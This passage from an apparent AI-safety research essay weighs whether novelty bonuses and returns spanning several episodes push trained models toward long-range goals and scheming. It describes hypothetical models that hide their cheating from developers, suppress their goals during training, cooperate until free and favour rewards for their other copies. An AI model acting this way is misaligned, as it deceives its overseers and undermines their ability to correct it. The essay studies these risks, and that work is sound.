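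However, these delays depend on how fast the agent acts. Jiang and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.6 per attempt instead of per step, which leaves 1% of a reward's value after nine attempts. Their model had at most three short attempts at a game or a shopping task. If each attempt were a week-long software project, and a trial could contain enough of them, the same discount factor would leave 1% of a reward's value after about nine weeks.

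Carlsmith raises the related problem that a model may not measure time by the calendar. It might learn to work within a budget of simulated steps or tokens, and it is unclear how that budget would carry over to the real world. An agent used to looking 500 steps ahead would look 33 seconds ahead in an Atari game but almost three weeks ahead in a job where it acted once an hour. He thinks this uncertainty makes beyond-episode goals more likely, because a within-episode goal has to be limited to a particular period of calendar time.

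A model also doesn't have to adopt its trainer's discount factor. The discount factor determines how strongly training rewards a model for caring about later events, but the model's goal might have no time limit. The table therefore shows how far a goal would have to generalise beyond the timescale that training rewards. For a game agent, it would have to generalise from minutes to months or years.

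The goal must also give the model a reason to pretend. While the trainer rewards novelty, a model with a novelty goal can pursue it openly and earn a high reward. The conflict begins when the trainer stops rewarding novelty and starts rewarding something else, such as correct answers or obedience. A model with a long-range novelty goal and an understanding of its training might then comply until it was free to explore. This order of events is realistic, because exploration bonuses often fade or end before the task training does. But the later training could also remove the novelty goal before the model had learned to protect it.

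### Do longer episodes make unlimited goals more likely?

Carlsmith considers what would happen if trainers used month-long episodes. Training would then punish a model for ignoring consequences up to a month away, but it still could not punish a model for ignoring distant galaxies in the year five trillion, because nothing that happened there could affect an update. Training would select against a model that sacrificed reward within the month for the sake of those galaxies, just as it would with five-minute episodes. The basic argument against beyond-episode goals therefore applies equally at both lengths.

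Even so, Carlsmith thinks longer episodes raise the probability somewhat. A model's goals may not be stored in one place where training can swap one for another. To produce a schemer, training might have to build up many of what he calls "scheming-conducive cognitive patterns" together, including habits of attention, beliefs about the distant future and practice in reasoning about it. A model trained on month-long tasks would probably already have more of these. He also has a hazy intuition, which he says he cannot justify, that such a model is more likely to go on to care about the indefinite future. Still, he names training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk of scheming.

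Simplicity doesn't justify that intuition. *Non-myopia stories*, a collection of arguments about why an AI might come to care about more than its current episode, describes an AI rewarded each day for the stamps it collects. Collecting stamps indefinitely is a simpler goal than collecting them until 11:59 pm, because it needs no time limit. But this favours an unlimited goal over any limited one. It gives no reason to expect a month-long limit to disappear more easily than a five-minute one, and Carlsmith doubts that five minutes is meaningfully simpler than a month. If simplicity turns novelty-seeking into an unlimited goal, it could do so even when the return stops at every reset.

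The remaining argument, from cognitive patterns, depends on what the agent has to learn. When her return continues past game over, Alice, the player who risks a jump to reach a secret room, only has to learn a bolder policy, which takes no new cognitive patterns. The language models in LaMer write reflections for a later attempt, so they practise working out what that attempt will need and recording it. If longer returns do teach patterns that help scheming, they are more likely to do so in tasks like this than in Montezuma's Revenge, even though LaMer uses no novelty bonus.

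Trainers might also use short episodes to create long-range goals on purpose. A company that wanted a model to maximise profit could not wait a year between updates, so it might reward actions that seemed likely to raise the year's profit. Carlsmith thinks this could produce a model that cares about long-term profit, or one that only tries to please its assessors. Assessments are also noisier than results. An assessor might correctly judge that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss that it will do serious harm to others, so training would not reliably distinguish a good long-range goal from a bad one.

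A novelty bonus has a similar structure, because it is an immediate reward for something that should help later. But the usual formulas contain no forecast. A bonus based on visit counts is the same for two equally rare rooms even if only one leads somewhere, so an agent cannot raise its bonus by predicting what a discovery will make possible. It could do so if the bonus were based on judgement. For example, if a trainer had a language model score research ideas by how many new lines of work they would open over the next decade, a model that made the same forecasts and chose ideas accordingly would get more reward. This resembles a case in *Non-myopia stories* in which a programmer scores each software feature by guessing how many users it will bring the company, and training leads the AI to optimise for long-term user growth. A novelty reward of this kind could favour concern for the distant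 future even if the return stopped at the end of every response.

### When one episode can help another

The debate about reward-seeking models shows why it matters whether episodes share a return. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The model may value the grader's approval for its own sake, or want it in order to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding modification. A model that values approval for its own sake may care only about reward on its current episode, or it may care about reward for every copy of the model, in this episode and others. A model that cares about every copy's reward is close to being a schemer, because it has a reason to protect the group's future rewards.

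A model could start out with the wider concern. The text that language models learn from usually refers to an AI by a single name, as though all its copies were one individual, and developers often train their models to have a consistent character. If a model that saw itself this way began to seek reward, it might seek it for all its copies.

Whether that concern would survive depends on the training. If episodes never affect one another, the model has no opportunity to act on the concern, so training does little to remove it. If episodes interact but each has its own reward, acting on the concern lowers the model's reward. Suppose a model finishes a task by cheating and then, in a separate episode, can earn a reward for honestly reporting what it did. A model that cared about future episodes might hide the cheating so that developers would not fix the loophole, and it would lose the reward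 for honesty. Similarly, if copies of a model work on the same software and each is scored on its own part, any time a copy spends helping another lowers its own score.

These losses could train the model to care only about its current episode. The change might be small, since both kinds of model want reward and differ mainly in which episodes' reward they count. Alternatively, the model could learn to protect its goal by suppressing its concern for other episodes during training so that it could act on that concern later. To do this, it would need to understand the training pressure and consistently plan around it.

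One published estimate for near-future models divides the probability among three kinds of reward-seeker:

| What the model wants | Credence |
|---|---|
| Reward on its current episode | 55% |
| Reward beyond the episode, and it guards this goal | 25% |
| Reward beyond the episode, and it does not guard this goal | 20% |

The estimate is tentative and based on judgement rather than a count of real models. It favours the first kind on the grounds that near-future models will not be very good at guarding their goals, that their sense of self is easy to change, and that some interaction between episodes is likely. It leaves a combined 45% for the other two. Developers' checks could favour models that guard their goals, because a model that cares about later episodes has a reason to pass inspection and reach deployment.

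A return that adds up reward over several episodes would reverse the pressure from interaction. Suppose one copy of a coding model can write notes that lower its own reward by 2 and raise the next copy's by 5. If training scores the copies separately, writing the notes changes the first copy's return by −2, so training discourages it. If the next copy's reward counts with a weight of w, the change is 5w − 2, which is positive when w is above 0.4. With the weight of 0.6 per attempt that Jiang and colleagues used, the change is +1, so training encourages writing the notes.

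Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, wherever one transcript ends and the next begins. It calls such actions terminal allies, because they all work unconditionally towards the same thing. Discounting doesn't have to set them against each other, since the return from one step is

G_t = r_t + γ·G_{t+1}

and anything that raises the next step's return also raises this one's. A return that stops at the reset breaks this chain. If it continues, the last action of one episode has a stake in everything the first action of the next is trying to achieve.

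The reversal is less alarming in one way, because it removes a reason for the model to learn concealment. Under separate scoring, a model that cares about other episodes loses reward by showing it. Under a shared return, it can help later episodes openly, and its trainers can see it do so. It would still have something to hide if it cared about events past the end of the shared return.

Novelty returns only partly reverse the pressure. The parallel copies of Montezuma's Revenge share a predictor but have separate returns, so they compete for the same novelty. Redwood Research suggests that models that want to outscore other attempts at the same input might be less likely to collude, and a shared novelty memory creates a milder form of that rivalry.

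The two returns in random network distillation also diverge slightly at the reset, because only the novelty return includes rewards from the next game. If the agent could commit to a plan for its next game, the plan that maximised its return before the reset would involve more exploration and fewer points than the one that maximised its return after it. An Atari game gives the agent no way to make such a commitment.

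Selection outside the return can also favour behaviour that helps later episodes, as population-based training did in the prisoner's dilemma. *Non-myopia stories* points out that researchers do something similar when they tune a training method and keep the version that works best. In exploration research, the best version is often the one that finds the most rooms over a whole run, so this choice favours preparation for later episodes. But researchers compare few versions, and Carlsmith thinks such pressure is generally weak enough compared with gradient descent to ignore.

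### The case that these rewards raise the risk

Suppose trainers give a capable language model a novelty return that spans many long projects, and files, notes and tools carry over from one project to the next. The model can then earn more reward by preparing for later discoveries. Training should favour a model that keeps track of what survives a reset, plans for its own later episodes and gives up progress now to keep options open, and these skills would also help a schemer.

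The trainers have also removed the clearest stopping point for the model's concern, because the model can notice a reset, but a discount factor has no clear cutoff. If the model forms an explicit goal, "find new things" may describe its rewards better than "find new things until the weight falls below 1%". The goal could also emerge later, when the model reflects on a mix of exploratory habits and decides what it wants. Redwood Research argues that when a model has both short-range and long-range goals, the long-range ones are somewhat likely to prevail when it reflects, because short-range goals give it less reason to preserve them.

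A goal of seeking unlimited novelty would be dangerous because no single discovery would satisfy it, and more computing power, time and freedom would always help the model pursue it. Carlsmith thinks that goals that benefit this much from extra resources lead to scheming more reliably than modest ones. When the trainers later replaced the novelty bonus with other rewards, a model that understood the situation would have a motive to cooperate for the time being.

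The weakest premise is that concern for a few later episodes grows into concern for the indefinite future. Training penalizes the longer goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the return, and the argument from simplicity applies just as well to agents with short returns. Reflection might not lengthen the goal either. Carlsmith notes that many people who reflect on what they value still choose short-term goals. There is also little evidence for the earlier step, that a novelty return would teach a general willingness to wait. RL² makes this harder to assume, because it often failed to learn to give up immediate reward even when doing so would have increased its return.

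### The case that they do not

The opposing case starts with how little preparation for later episodes the existing methods require. An agent receives a novelty bonus immediately, and even a return that continues past the reset rewards preparation only if something useful carries over. A return that does reward preparation lengthens the incentivized episode by a limited amount, and it still penalises sacrifices made for anything beyond that.

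Habits can also produce the same behavior as a goal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, an essay on predicting an AI's motivations from how training selected it, describes three kinds of mind that could behave almost identically in training. Some want reward or influence for its own sake, while schemers want it as a means to some long-term end. The third kind are "kludges", collections of narrower motives that happen to suit the training tasks. An agent that opens doors, picks up keys and turns towards unfamiliar shapes out of habit is a kludge, and in training it might earn as much reward for novelty as a schemer would.

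A schemer must do extra reasoning to keep checking whether good behaviour is still the best way to reach its distant goal. Redwood Research suggests that if this reasoning never changes what the model does in training, it may weaken or never develop. Novelty bonuses could increase this disadvantage, because they tend to shrink each time a place is visited, and an agent that spends effort on distant plans may reach new places later than its rivals.

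The weakest part of this case is its assumption that habits will remain enough. The evidence for habits comes mostly from small agents with little memory and no idea that they are in training. Even simple policies went beyond habit when Creus Castanyer and colleagues gave them visit counts. A language model could keep a similar record in its own notes, and some models already adjust their behaviour to what they believe a grader rewards. The essay on behavioural selection notes that it leaves out reflection, which might be the main influence on what AIs want. It adds that AIs' motives are likely to change during deployment as they gain memory and better ways to communicate with one another. A model could therefore finish training with only exploratory habits and form a long-range goal later, when novelty returns no longer shaped its behaviour.
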